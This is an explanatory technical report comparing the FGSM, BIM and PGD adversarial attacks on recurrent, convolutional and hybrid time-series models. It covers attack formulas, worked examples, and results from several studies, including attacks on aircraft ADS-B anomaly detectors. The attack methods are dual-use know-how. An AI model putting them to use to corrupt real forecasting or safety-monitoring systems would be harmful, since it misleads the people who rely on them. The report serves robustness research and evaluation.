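# FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks on recurrent and convolutional time-series models, and why a single step can look stronger

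## What are FGSM, BIM and PGD, and how do they act on a time series?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) attack a neural network by making small, deliberate changes to its input to make its output worse. All three take the direction of those changes from the gradient of the network's error, which gives, for each input value, how fast the error would rise if that value increased slightly. FGSM changes the input once, while BIM and PGD make a series of smaller changes and recompute the gradient before each one. Researchers devised the attacks for images between 2014 and 2017, and others have since applied them to time series such as hourly temperatures, electricity demand and brain recordings.

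### The models and the two measures

A time series is a sequence of measurements in chronological order. A forecaster takes a window of recent values and predicts what comes next. In *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, Galib and Bashyal (2023) cut their series into windows of 24 steps, gave the model the first 23 values and had it predict the last. A classifier takes a stretch of a series and returns a probability for each label. Their classifier predicted from an electroencephalogram whether a person's eyes were open or shut.

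Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until a loss is small. The loss is usually the mean squared error for forecasters and the cross-entropy for classifiers. For a single example, the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label.

Papers on these attacks often measure damage by root mean squared error (RMSE) for forecasts and accuracy for classifiers. RMSE is the square root of the average squared residual, where a residual is the forecast minus the true value. Residuals of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3 give an RMSE of about 0.19, mostly because of the 0.3. A higher RMSE after an attack means more damage. Accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier labels correctly, so lower accuracy means more damage. Accuracy is the coarser measure. For example, an attack on a two-label classifier may lower the probability of the correct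 label from 0.9 to 0.6, which raises the loss about fivefold but does not change the accuracy.

The models differ in how they turn the window into an output. A simple recurrent network (RNN, or Elman network) processes the window one value at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it at each step from the current value and the previous state: hₜ = tanh(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b). The weights W, U and b are the same at every step. An output layer converts the last state into a forecast or a set of probabilities. *An Experimental Review on Deep Learning Architectures for Time Series Forecasting* (Lara-Benítez, Carranza-García and Riquelme, 2021) attributes the weakness of this design to training, where gradients tend to explode or vanish as they pass back through many steps.

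The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a memory cell with gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1. An input gate controls what enters the cell, a forget gate controls what stays there, and an output gate controls what the rest of the network receives. A stacked LSTM feeds the output of one LSTM layer into another. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell. One gate blends the old hidden state with a new candidate state, and another sets how much of the old state goes into that candidate. *Deep Learning for Time Series Classification and Extrinsic Regression* (2023), a survey, describes the GRU as the simpler of the two.

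A one-dimensional convolutional neural network (CNN) slides a short filter along the window and computes a weighted sum at each position, without carrying state from one step to the next. Ismail Fawaz (2020), in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, gives the example of a filter with weights ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, which produces a moving average. A CNN learns the weights of many filters during training, applies a non-linear function to the result of each one, and combines the results in later layers to produce the output.

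Hybrid models combine convolution with recurrence. A CNN-LSTM runs convolutions over the window, then passes the filtered sequence to an LSTM. A ConvLSTM keeps the LSTM's gates but computes them with convolutions instead of full connections, both from input to state and from one state to the next. *Convolutional LSTM Network* (2015) introduced the ConvLSTM for short-range rainfall forecasting.

These differences hardly matter to an attacker at the outset, because all three attacks need only the model's gradients with respect to its input values. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for the weights during training, can compute these too.

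### The attacker's problem and the three rules

Let x be the window, y the true next value or label, f the model and L the loss. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible without moving any value in the window by more than ε. This limit is the perturbation budget, and the permitted inputs form a box around x with sides of length 2ε.

Write g(x) for the gradient of L(f(x), y) with respect to the window. The rules are then:

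| Attack | Starting point | Update | Number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | x | x′ = x + ε · sign(g(x)) | 1 |
| BIM | x₀ = x | xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(g(xₖ))) | K |
| PGD | x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u random between −ε and ε | as for BIM | K from each starting point |

The sign function replaces every positive slope with +1, every negative slope with −1 and a slope of exactly zero with 0. Because it ignores the size of the slope, a value that barely affects the forecast moves as far as one that dominates it. The step size α is the distance that BIM and PGD move each value per update. Clipping then moves any value outside the range from x − ε to x + ε back to the nearest limit. For images, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) also clips to the valid pixel range of 0 to 255. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series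 Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) keeps only the ε limit.

PGD starts at a random point inside the box instead of at its centre. With restarts, the attacker repeats the run from several random points and keeps the result with the highest loss. Some papers call any iterated version PGD. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) distinguishes PGD from BIM only by the random start and the restarts, and this report follows the same convention.

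The product K × α is the reach of an iterative attack, the furthest it can carry a value before clipping. Kurakin and colleagues took steps of one grey level and chose the number of steps so that the attack could get to the edge of the box: for ε = 16 their formula gives 20 steps. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, used 200 steps of 0.001 with ε = 0.2, so their reach exactly equalled the budget, and a value whose slope changed sign even once on the way would have ended short of the edge. (Their printed listing of BIM adds each step to the original series instead of the current one. Taken literally, it would never move a value by more than α, and Kurakin and colleagues' rule is the one to follow.)

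All three attacks are white-box attacks when the attacker computes the gradient on the model under test, which requires access to its weights. They also use the true answer y. In an evaluation y is known, but a real attacker on a forecaster would have to guess it because it lies in the future. Using the model's own forecast as y does not work, because the residual is then zero and so is the gradient of the squared error. Not knowing y is less of a problem when attacking a classifier, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked theirs without using the test labels.

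Unlike separate photographs, time-series windows overlap, so with 23-step windows a single hourly reading can take part in 23 forecasts. The attacks treat each window separately and may raise a reading in one window while lowering the same reading in the next. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, object that nobody could tamper with a real record this way, because a past reading has only one value. Per-window results therefore show how fragile each forecast is by itself, and probably overstate what someone falsifying a meter could do.

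### A worked example

For example, a linear forecaster might predict the next value from a window of three values, a, b and c, as 0.2a − 0.5b + 1.2c. For the window (0.40, 0.50, 0.60), its forecast is 0.55. If the true next value is 0.50, the residual is 0.05.

The gradient of the squared error is twice the residual times the weights, which is (0.02, −0.05, 0.12), and its signs are (+, −, +). With ε = 0.1, FGSM raises a and c by 0.1 and lowers b by 0.1. The forecast rises to 0.74 and the residual to 0.24.

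BIM with α = 0.06 and two steps can move each value by up to 0.12 before clipping. The first step gives (0.46, 0.44, 0.66) and a residual of 0.164. The gradient signs have not changed, so the second step leads to (0.52, 0.38, 0.72), which is clipped to (0.50, 0.40, 0.70), the same point FGSM reaches. If α were 0.03, the two steps would end at (0.46, 0.44, 0.66), short of the perturbation limit, and BIM would look weaker than FGSM even though the best point on this model is the same for both.

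A curved version of the model replaces the term 0.2a with 0.096 − 10(a − 0.44)², which has the same value at a = 0.40 but peaks at a = 0.44. The forecast for the clean window is still 0.55, and the gradient signs there are still (+, −, +). FGSM moves a past the peak to 0.50, where the new term adds less to the forecast than it did at 0.40. BIM's first step also overshoots the peak, to 0.46, but the gradient with respect to a is negative there, so the second step reduces a.

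| Forecaster | Attack (ε = 0.1, α = 0.06) | Window after the attack | Forecast | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | FGSM | 0.50, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Linear | BIM, two steps | 0.50, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Curved | FGSM | 0.50, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Curved | BIM, two steps | 0.40, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Curved | PGD, two steps from (0.35, 0.55, 0.55) | 0.30, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |

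In the last row, the clean forecast is slightly too high, so FGSM and BIM both push it higher. However, the largest error in the box comes from a forecast that is far too low. PGD starts from the random point (0.35, 0.55, 0.55), where the forecast is already below the true value, so the gradient's signs reverse and PGD reaches that larger error. A different random point could have led PGD to push the forecast up too, which is the reason for restarts.

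### What ε = 0.1 means

The change that a budget ε allows depends on how the data are scaled. Suppose a temperature record runs from −10 °C to 30 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C. Scaling to the range 0–1 divides by the 40-degree range, so ε = 0.1 lets the attacker move every reading by up to 4 °C. Standardising divides by the standard deviation instead, so the same ε allows only 0.8 °C. The step size and the RMSE convert in the same way.

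Image research has the same ambiguity. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits with pixels between 0 and 1. They used ε = 0.1 on small colour photographs preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so that budget was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

### Where the attacks came from, and the usual expectation

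Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM and explained why it should work. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, a sign step shifts its output by ε × m × n. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. In the linear example above, the shift is 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 1.2) = 0.19, which is exactly the rise in the forecast. They argued that neural networks, including LSTMs, behave linearly enough for the same step to work on them. Short windows should therefore be harder to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found this among 85 classification datasets, where the one with the shortest series, 24 values, was the second hardest to attack.

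Kurakin and colleagues introduced BIM in 2016, in a study of whether attacked images still fool a classifier when printed and photographed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced PGD in its present form and used it for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. In the name, "projected" refers to the return to the box, and "descent" refers to descending the negative of the loss, which raises the loss.

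With white-box access, an iterative attack is usually expected to do at least as much damage as a single step. One reason is that BIM with K = 1 and α = ε is FGSM, so BIM with the best settings cannot do worse. Mądry and colleagues also found iterative attacks stronger in their experiments. Their adversarially trained network for handwritten digits kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. On colour photographs, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, which suggests that a single well-configured run seldom does much worse than the best of many.

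But the argument from definition applies to the best settings, and an experiment reports only one setting, which may not be the best. Kurakin and colleagues had already found a partial exception. BIM produced better attacks at budgets below 48 grey levels (about 0.19 on a 0–1 scale) but then stopped improving, while accuracy under FGSM kept falling, to almost zero at 128. They attributed this fall to the amount of noise, which at that size also made the pictures unrecognisable to people.

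Galib and Bashyal's report that FGSM was the strongest of the three attacks on their seven time-series models therefore needs explaining. The settings of their iterative attacks may have left part of the perturbation budget unused or made the steps too large. The other possibility is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to lead the attack to damaging inputs that exist within the budget.

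## Which attack does the most damage in published comparisons?

In most published comparisons on time series, BIM does more damage than FGSM, as theory predicts. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found this on average over 85 classification datasets, and three later studies of forecasters and anomaly detectors found it in every case they tested. Galib and Bashyal report the main exception, though FGSM clearly leads in only about half of their results. Fewer studies include PGD, and its rank varies more. All the results below come from white-box attacks.

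### Forecasters

Mode and Hoque attacked a CNN, an LSTM and a GRU, each with three layers, on two tasks. In one, the models predicted a household's electricity use for the next hour from 14 hours of readings such as voltage and current. In the other, they predicted Google's opening share price from 60 days of prices and trading volumes. At ε = 0.2, with the 200 small steps described earlier, BIM raised the RMSE more than FGSM in all six cases:

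| Forecaster | Electricity, FGSM | Electricity, BIM | Share price, FGSM | Share price, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | +19.9% | +25.9% | +16.0% | +35.2% |
| LSTM | +12.3% | +22.9% | +12.9% | +27.2% |
| GRU | +11.0% | +21.7% | +13.1% | +28.9% |

Individual forecasts could change much more than these averages. For one hour, the CNN predicted 2.10 kW from the clean data, 1.36 kW after FGSM and 0.37 kW after BIM. BIM's larger effect suggests that the code used in the experiments built each step on the previous one, although the printed listing does not.

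Mode and Hoque then varied ε for the LSTM on electricity and the GRU on share prices. As ε grew, RMSE kept rising under BIM but rose little under FGSM, so the gap between the two attacks widened.

Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, measured the gap at more budgets. They averaged the same household's electricity data by day, scaled it to 0–1 and trained an LSTM to predict each day from the one before. Their second model, an encoder-decoder LSTM, used five days of sensor readings to predict how many days remained before a hard disk failed. In this design, one LSTM condenses the input into a fixed list of numbers and another turns that list into a sequence of predictions.

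For BIM, they set α = 0.01 and took the smaller of 4 + ε/α and 1.25 × ε/α as the number of steps. With ε = 0.2 that is 24 steps, giving a reach of 0.24, a little more than the budget. BIM produced the higher RMSE in all ten comparisons:

| Data | ε | RMSE under FGSM | RMSE under BIM | BIM higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (scaled to 0–1) | 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.129 | 10% |
| | 0.10 | 0.174 | 0.203 | 17% |
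| | 0.15 | 0.237 | 0.287 | 21% |
| | 0.20 | 0.304 | 0.378 | 24% |
| | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.458 | 22% |
| Hard disks (scaled to 0–255) | 3 | 0.124 | 0.134 | 8% |
| | 5 | 0.168 | 0.190 | 13% |
| | 7 | 0.215 | 0.251 | 16% |
| | 9 | 0.261 | 0.308 | 18% |
| | 11 | 0.298 | 0.361 | 21% |

Here, too, BIM's advantage mostly grew with the budget. But FGSM's damage also kept growing, unlike in Mode and Hoque's experiments. On the electricity data, RMSE under FGSM more than tripled between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.25.

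The hard-disk budgets look enormous only because the data are scaled from 0 to 255, where ε = 3 is about 1% of the range and ε = 11 about 4%. Krishan and colleagues first tried budgets of 0.05 to 0.2 on this model, which raised its error by less than 5%, and concluded that the model was inherently robust to small perturbations. A simpler explanation is that 0.2 is less than a thousandth of the range here, but a fifth of the range in the electricity data.

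The two studies also show why percentage increases from different papers are hard to compare. Both attacked an LSTM trained on the same household's electricity data with ε = 0.2, but FGSM raised the RMSE by 12.3% in Mode and Hoque's experiment and by 298% in Krishan and colleagues'. The experiments differed in forecasting task, time resolution and clean error, and possibly in scaling. The ranking of attacks within each study is more informative than the size of the damage.

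### Classifiers

The broadest evidence on classifiers comes from the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled time series that includes heart recordings, food spectra and sensor readings from factories. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections between its layers, on each of 85 datasets. They set ε = 0.1 and used the default BIM step size and number of steps from CleverHans, a software library of attacks.

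Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report that FGSM lowered accuracy by 43.2 percentage points on average and BIM by 56.89. The results for each dataset, which they published with their code, give a mean accuracy of 83.2% on clean data, 40.0% under FGSM and 27.3% under BIM. BIM's average drop in these results is 55.89 points, exactly one less than the paper's figure, so 56.89 is probably a misprint.

A Wilcoxon signed-rank test comparing the two attacks gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. The test ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between the attacks and checks whether the larger differences favour one attack more often than expected by chance. With a p-value this low, chance differences between datasets are very unlikely to explain BIM's lead.

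Accuracy was lower under BIM on 77 of the 85 datasets and lower under FGSM on four, with ties on the other four. The four datasets where FGSM did more damage were all about finger bones, and the margins were 1.0 to 2.7 points. BIM's margins varied far more. On "wafer", a dataset from semiconductor manufacturing, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 86.6% under FGSM and to 7.3% under BIM. On "Two_Patterns", which is simulated, both attacks had little effect, and accuracy was 98.2% under FGSM and 96.7% under BIM. On the archive's smallest dataset, where the ResNet's accuracy was only 30.1% before the attacks, both attacks raised it. A study that used only one dataset could have found a huge advantage for BIM, almost no difference or a small advantage for FGSM, depending on the dataset.

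Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, a bachelor's thesis, added PGD and used all 128 datasets in a later version of the archive. The models were three self-supervised encoders, networks that learn without labels to turn a series into a list of features. A separate classifier, a support vector machine, then assigned the label. Series2Vec learns by predicting how similar two series are. TS2Vec learns to give the same moment similar features in differently cropped and masked copies of a series. TS-TCC also compares altered copies, and in addition predicts features of later time steps. With ε = 0.1, the mean drops in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

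| Encoder | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series2Vec | 8.1 | 15.9 | 20.5 |
| TS2Vec | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| TS-TCC | 7.8 | 5.4 | 13.5 |

Kroll concludes that FGSM was the weakest attack on all three encoders, followed by BIM and then PGD, but only the Series2Vec figures fit that order. On TS2Vec, the three attacks did almost the same damage. On TS-TCC, PGD did the most damage, but FGSM did more than BIM. This is the closest any of the other studies comes to Galib and Bashyal's result.

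On TS-TCC, FGSM's lead of 2.4 points over BIM is suggestive at best. The drops for this encoder had standard deviations of 12 to 16 points across the 128 datasets, which leaves an uncertainty of a little over one point in each mean. PGD's lead of 8.1 points over BIM is well beyond that uncertainty. In Kroll's algorithms, BIM and PGD differ only in PGD's random start, so the starting point seems to have mattered a great deal on this encoder. Kroll suspects gradient masking.

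All three attacks did much less damage to Kroll's encoders than Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had found with the same nominal budget. FGSM lowered their ResNet's accuracy by 43 points on average, and that of Kroll's encoders by only 6 to 8. On ChlorineConcentration, BIM reduced the ResNet's accuracy from 83.5% to 11.8%. PGD reduced Series2Vec's accuracy from 74% to about 26% and TS2Vec's from 75% to 43%, but TS-TCC lost only a few points from an already low 56%. The encoders may be more robust, or the attacks may have missed damaging inputs within the budget, and it is impossible to tell which from accuracy under these attacks.

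Kroll cites a 2020 benchmark by Siddiqui and colleagues to support the usual order. That study mainly compared defences for time-series classifiers, and its attacks included FGSM and PGD, with budgets from 0.05 to 0.3. Kroll says it covered three architectures, but Galib and Bashyal say it used a single classifier.

More recent work assumes that iterative attacks are strong and tries to reduce the computation they need. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network, a generator, to produce the perturbation directly. They compared it with FGSM and with an iterated FGSM that follows the same rule as BIM. The classifiers were recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers, which relate every part of a series to every other part. They set the step size of the iterative attack to at least ε/K, so that its K steps could together cover the full budget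 ε.

They report that the generator roughly matched strong gradient-based attacks and took less time per example. The generator attacks a new series in one pass, but training it requires either many gradients from the target model or examples that the iterative attack has already produced, so the result does not show that one gradient step is enough. Two of their three datasets, GunPoint and Strawberry, also appear in the 2019 results for the ResNet, where BIM lowered accuracy far more than FGSM did. Accuracy on GunPoint was 31.3% under FGSM and 6.7% under BIM, and on Strawberry it was 21.9% and 3.8%.

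### Anomaly detectors

Aircraft broadcast their position, altitude, speed and heading over a system called ADS-B, which cannot confirm who sent a message. Airlines and controllers could use neural networks to spot false or faulty records. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models*, attacked four such detectors.

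Two of them, an LSTM and a GRU, predict the next record and raise an alarm if the actual one is too different. The other two, an LSTM encoder-decoder and a variational autoencoder (VAE), compress the records, reconstruct them and raise an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. Luo and colleagues trained the detectors on 50 flights and tested them on 40 others, in which half of the records contained simulated anomalies. With ε = 0.05 and 50 BIM steps of 0.001, BIM reduced accuracy more on all four:

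| Detector | Accuracy on clean data | Under FGSM | Under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 90.1% | 72.1% | 56.0% |
| GRU | 90.0% | 73.2% | 57.1% |
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 91.8% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| VAE | 93.7% | 83.7% | 67.1% |

All of this damage came from false alarms. The LSTM flagged 9% of normal records as anomalous on clean data, 52% under FGSM and 85% under BIM. The share of real anomalies it missed fell from 10.7% on clean data to 3.7% under FGSM and 2.9% under BIM. Both attacks increase the detector's prediction error, and a larger error triggers the alarm whether or not the record is genuine. Someone trying to hide a false aircraft would need to reduce the error, which these experiments did not test.

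As Luo and colleagues increased ε, accuracy levelled off near 50% under both FGSM and BIM. Half of the test records were anomalous, so a detector that flags every record still scores 50%. BIM lowered accuracy much more than FGSM at ε = 0.05, but at a large enough ε the same experiment would have shown little difference between them.

They also proposed an attack called TNAI-FGSM, which reduced the LSTM's accuracy further, to 51.4%. Despite its name, it is iterative. It ran for 50 iterations, as BIM did, but averaged each gradient over neighbouring time steps and added it to the gradients from earlier iterations.

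### The seven-model study

Galib and Bashyal trained seven models (an LSTM, a stacked LSTM, a GRU, an RNN, a CNN, a CNN-LSTM and a ConvLSTM) on each of six datasets and ran all three attacks on each of the 42 combinations. Four of the five forecasting datasets contain hourly readings: temperature, humidity and wind speed in a city over ten years, and electricity consumption in the eastern United States over three years. The fifth, Hurricane, contains tropical cyclone wind speeds at six-hour intervals. The classification dataset, Eye State, is a single 117-second brain recording.

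The perturbation budget was between 0.1 and 0.3 and the step size between 0.1 and 0.2, but the paper does not give the values used for each result. It also omits the number of steps BIM and PGD took in the attacks, though it gives five for adversarial training. Galib and Bashyal tuned the settings separately for each attack and model, so the three attacks may not have had the same budget in each comparison. If FGSM had a larger one, that could explain some of its lead.

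The figures below are averages over the seven models. They are RMSE for the five forecasting datasets and accuracy for Eye State, where lower accuracy means more damage.

| Dataset | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Ranking across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Consumption | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.20 | FGSM strongest and BIM weakest in all 7 |
| Hurricane | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | FGSM strongest in all 7; BIM weakest in 5 |
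| Eye State | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.62 | FGSM strongest in 5, PGD in 2; BIM weakest in all 7 |
| Temperature | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | FGSM and BIM tied in all 7; PGD weakest in all 7 |
| Humidity | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | FGSM and BIM tied in 6, BIM ahead in 1; PGD weakest in all 7 |
| Wind Speed | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | FGSM and BIM tied in all 7; PGD weakest in 6 |

The differences between attacks are by far the largest on the Power Consumption dataset. The LSTM's RMSE rose from 0.03 to 0.26 under FGSM, 0.18 under PGD and 0.09 under BIM. For every model on this dataset, the RMSE under BIM was less than half that under FGSM. No other study here reports an iterative attack so much weaker than a single-step one.

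FGSM also did the most damage in the Hurricane results, but by much smaller margins. RMSE under FGSM was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than under the next strongest attack. Errors were already large without an attack, especially for the CNN-LSTM, whose RMSE rose from 0.43 to 0.60 under FGSM.

On Eye State, FGSM and PGD were close. FGSM reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 82% to 59%, and PGD reduced it to 62%. FGSM also lowered the RNN's accuracy by one percentage point more than PGD did, but PGD did more damage to the CNN, by one point, and to the ConvLSTM, by five. BIM was the weakest attack, lowering accuracy by about 6 points on average, compared with 18 for FGSM. But all seven models were trained on the same two-minute recording, and the 85-dataset study shows how much such margins can depend on the dataset.

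On the three weather datasets, FGSM and BIM produced the same RMSE to two decimal places in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was the stacked LSTM on Humidity, with an RMSE of 0.13 under BIM and 0.12 under FGSM. Rounding could hide small differences. A printed value of 0.09 can stand for anything from 0.085 to 0.095, so one attack's RMSE could be about 10% higher than the other's. In Mode and Hoque's experiment, the CNN's RMSE on the electricity data was 5% higher under BIM than under FGSM, and two decimals would often hide a gap of that size.

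In the weather results, the GRU, RNN, CNN and CNN-LSTM each have the same clean RMSE and the same three attacked RMSEs on Temperature as on Wind Speed, so 16 values match. This may be a coincidence, since the values are small and rounded, or someone may have copied figures from one table to the other. If the figures were copied, the 20 ties come from fewer separate experiments than it seems.

Across all six datasets, FGSM alone was strongest in 19 of the 42 combinations, BIM alone in one and PGD alone in two. FGSM and BIM tied for first in the other 20, and PGD joined the tie in one of those. Galib and Bashyal describe FGSM as much stronger than both other attacks and BIM as the poor performer. Their description fits the Power Consumption results well and the Eye State and Hurricane results partly, but on the weather datasets BIM matched FGSM and PGD was usually the weakest. FGSM ranked first,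 PGD second and BIM last in 17 of the 42 combinations.

FGSM did more damage than PGD in 39 of the 42 combinations and more than BIM in 21. Explaining only BIM's weakness on Power Consumption would therefore leave out the more consistent pattern, which is FGSM's advantage over PGD.

### Repeats and error bars

None of these studies reports how much its ranking would change if the models were retrained from different random starting weights. Kroll ran each combination of encoder, attack and dataset with a single random seed, and gives standard deviations only across datasets. Luo and colleagues averaged over 40 flights but do not report the spread. Mode and Hoque, Krishan and colleagues, and Galib and Bashyal give single values without error bars.

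The omission matters less for FGSM and BIM, which are deterministic once the model is trained. Each comparison also ran both attacks on the same model, so a model that happens to be fragile tends to do badly under both. PGD's random start adds another source of variation. One-point differences such as those between FGSM and PGD on Eye State could easily reverse in a second run. FGSM's lead on Power Consumption is so large that a reversal is unlikely, and it appeared in all seven models, though they used the same data.

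### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Models and data | Attack settings | Damage | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2019) | ResNet classifier; 85 UCR datasets | ε = 0.1; α and K at library defaults | Mean accuracy drop: FGSM 43.2 points, BIM 56.89 | BIM on average and on 77 of 85 datasets |
| Mode and Hoque (2020) | CNN, LSTM and GRU forecasters; electricity and share prices | ε = 0.2; α = 0.001; K = 200 | RMSE increase: FGSM 11–19.9%, BIM 21.7–35.2% | BIM in 6 of 6 cases |
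| Galib and Bashyal (2023) | Seven recurrent, convolutional and hybrid models; five forecasting datasets and one classification dataset | ε = 0.1–0.3; α = 0.1–0.2; K not stated | Mean RMSE on Power Consumption: FGSM 0.26, PGD 0.20, BIM 0.09 | FGSM alone in 19 of 42 cases, tied with BIM in 20 |
| Krishan and colleagues (2024) | LSTM on electricity; encoder-decoder LSTM on hard disks | ε = 0.05–0.25 and 3–11; α = 0.01; K from a formula | RMSE on electricity at ε = 0.2: FGSM 0.304, BIM 0.378 | BIM in 10 of 10 cases |
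| Luo and colleagues (2024) | Four anomaly detectors; aircraft broadcasts | ε = 0.05; α = 0.001; K = 50 | LSTM accuracy: FGSM 72.1%, BIM 56.0% | BIM over FGSM in 4 of 4 cases |
| Kroll (2025) | Three self-supervised encoders; 128 UCR datasets | ε = 0.1 | Mean accuracy drop on TS-TCC: PGD 13.5 points, FGSM 7.8, BIM 5.4 | PGD on two encoders; nearly level on the third |
| Baronov and colleagues (2026) | Recurrent, convolutional and transformer classifiers; three datasets | Iterative α between ε/K and ε | Generator comparable to strong gradient-based attacks, by their account | No clear winner; the generator was faster |

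## How do step size and budget decide the ranking?

For a linear forecaster, the damage from each attack can be calculated exactly, so any difference between attacks must come from their settings. FGSM does the most damage the budget ε allows. BIM does the same if its steps add up to at least ε. PGD may need steps that add up to 2ε, because it can start at the opposite edge of the allowed range.

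### FGSM and BIM on a linear forecaster

Let the forecaster be f(x) = w·x + b, with residual r = f(x) − y on the clean window. A change δ turns the residual into r + w·δ. Each entry of δ is at most ε in absolute value, so w·δ lies between −ε‖w‖₁ and ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The absolute error after any permitted attack is therefore at most |r| + ε‖w‖₁.

FGSM reaches this limit. The gradient of the squared error is 2rw, so FGSM moves each value by ε in the direction that pushes the residual further from zero. Each weight wᵢ adds ε|wᵢ| to the error, for a total of |r| + ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues explained FGSM with this linear argument, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) restates it for a single weighted sum.

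BIM's first step has the same direction as FGSM's and makes the residual larger without changing its sign, so the gradient signs stay the same for the rest of the run. Each value moves by α per step until it reaches the edge of the box, and the error after K steps is |r| + min(Kα, ε)‖w‖₁. On this model, BIM therefore matches FGSM when Kα ≥ ε and is weaker otherwise.

For example, with w = (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05), r = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, FGSM raises the error from 0.02 to 0.12 because the weights add up to 1. BIM with α = 0.01 raises it to 0.07 after five steps, so FGSM's error is 71% higher than BIM's at that point. BIM reaches 0.12 after ten steps, and more steps don't change the error.

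The one exception is a residual of exactly zero, where FGSM and BIM do not move but PGD can, thanks to its random start.

### What a random start costs

PGD first moves each value by a random amount u between −ε and ε. Suppose that the attack then pushes a value upwards with reach t = Kα. The value ends at u + t or at ε, whichever is lower. If it started below ε − t, it falls short of the edge by ε − t − u. Averaged over all possible u, the shortfall is (2ε − t)²/(4ε), so the average movement from the original value is

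ε − (2ε − t)²/(4ε) = t − t²/(4ε), for t up to 2ε.

| Reach | BIM's movement, as a share of ε | PGD's average movement, as a share of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | 50% | 44% |
| ε | 100% | 75% |
| 1.25ε | 100% | 86% |
| 1.5ε | 100% | 94% |
| 2ε | 100% | 100% |

A reach of 2ε is necessary because a value that starts at the wrong edge has to cross the whole box. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that, for image models trained on FGSM examples, adding a random step to FGSM mattered mainly because it made the perturbations smaller, not because of the randomness itself.

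The formula assumes that the attack direction does not depend on the starting point. This holds for a two-label classifier with a linear score, because the gradient of the cross-entropy always points away from the correct label. In forecasting, the direction depends on the sign of the residual at the starting point, and the random start can reverse that sign.

If the random start reverses the sign of the residual, PGD pushes the forecast the wrong way. With enough reach, it ends with an error of ε‖w‖₁ − |r|, which is 2|r| less than FGSM achieves. This error is always positive, because a random start can reverse the sign only if ε‖w‖₁ exceeds |r|. Extra steps do not help, because each one makes the residual larger in the wrong direction.

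In the example above, suppose PGD starts at (−0.08, 0, 0, 0) relative to the clean window. This lowers the forecast by 0.04 and changes the residual from 0.02 to −0.02. PGD then lowers all four values to the edge of the box, and after 20 steps the error is 0.08 instead of 0.12. About 30% of random starts reverse the residual's sign in this way. The chance that five independent starts all do so is about one in 400, so an attacker who keeps the best of five results will nearly always avoid the problem.

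A random start can also help PGD. If it pushes the forecast far to one side, PGD continues in that direction and has less distance to cover. Averaged over all starting points, PGD's error in the example is 0.095 after ten steps and 0.108 after 20. The average movement after ten steps, weighted by each value's influence on the forecast, is 87% of the budget instead of 75%. With 23 equally important readings, the random movements largely cancel out and the figure is close to 80%.

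### A near-test of the shortfall

Su and colleagues gave their iterative attacks ten steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.1, so the steps could add up to exactly the budget. In one experiment, they attacked each window of road traffic data separately on TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster. FGSM and BIM each raised the mean squared error by 85.88%, and PGD raised it by 59.57%.

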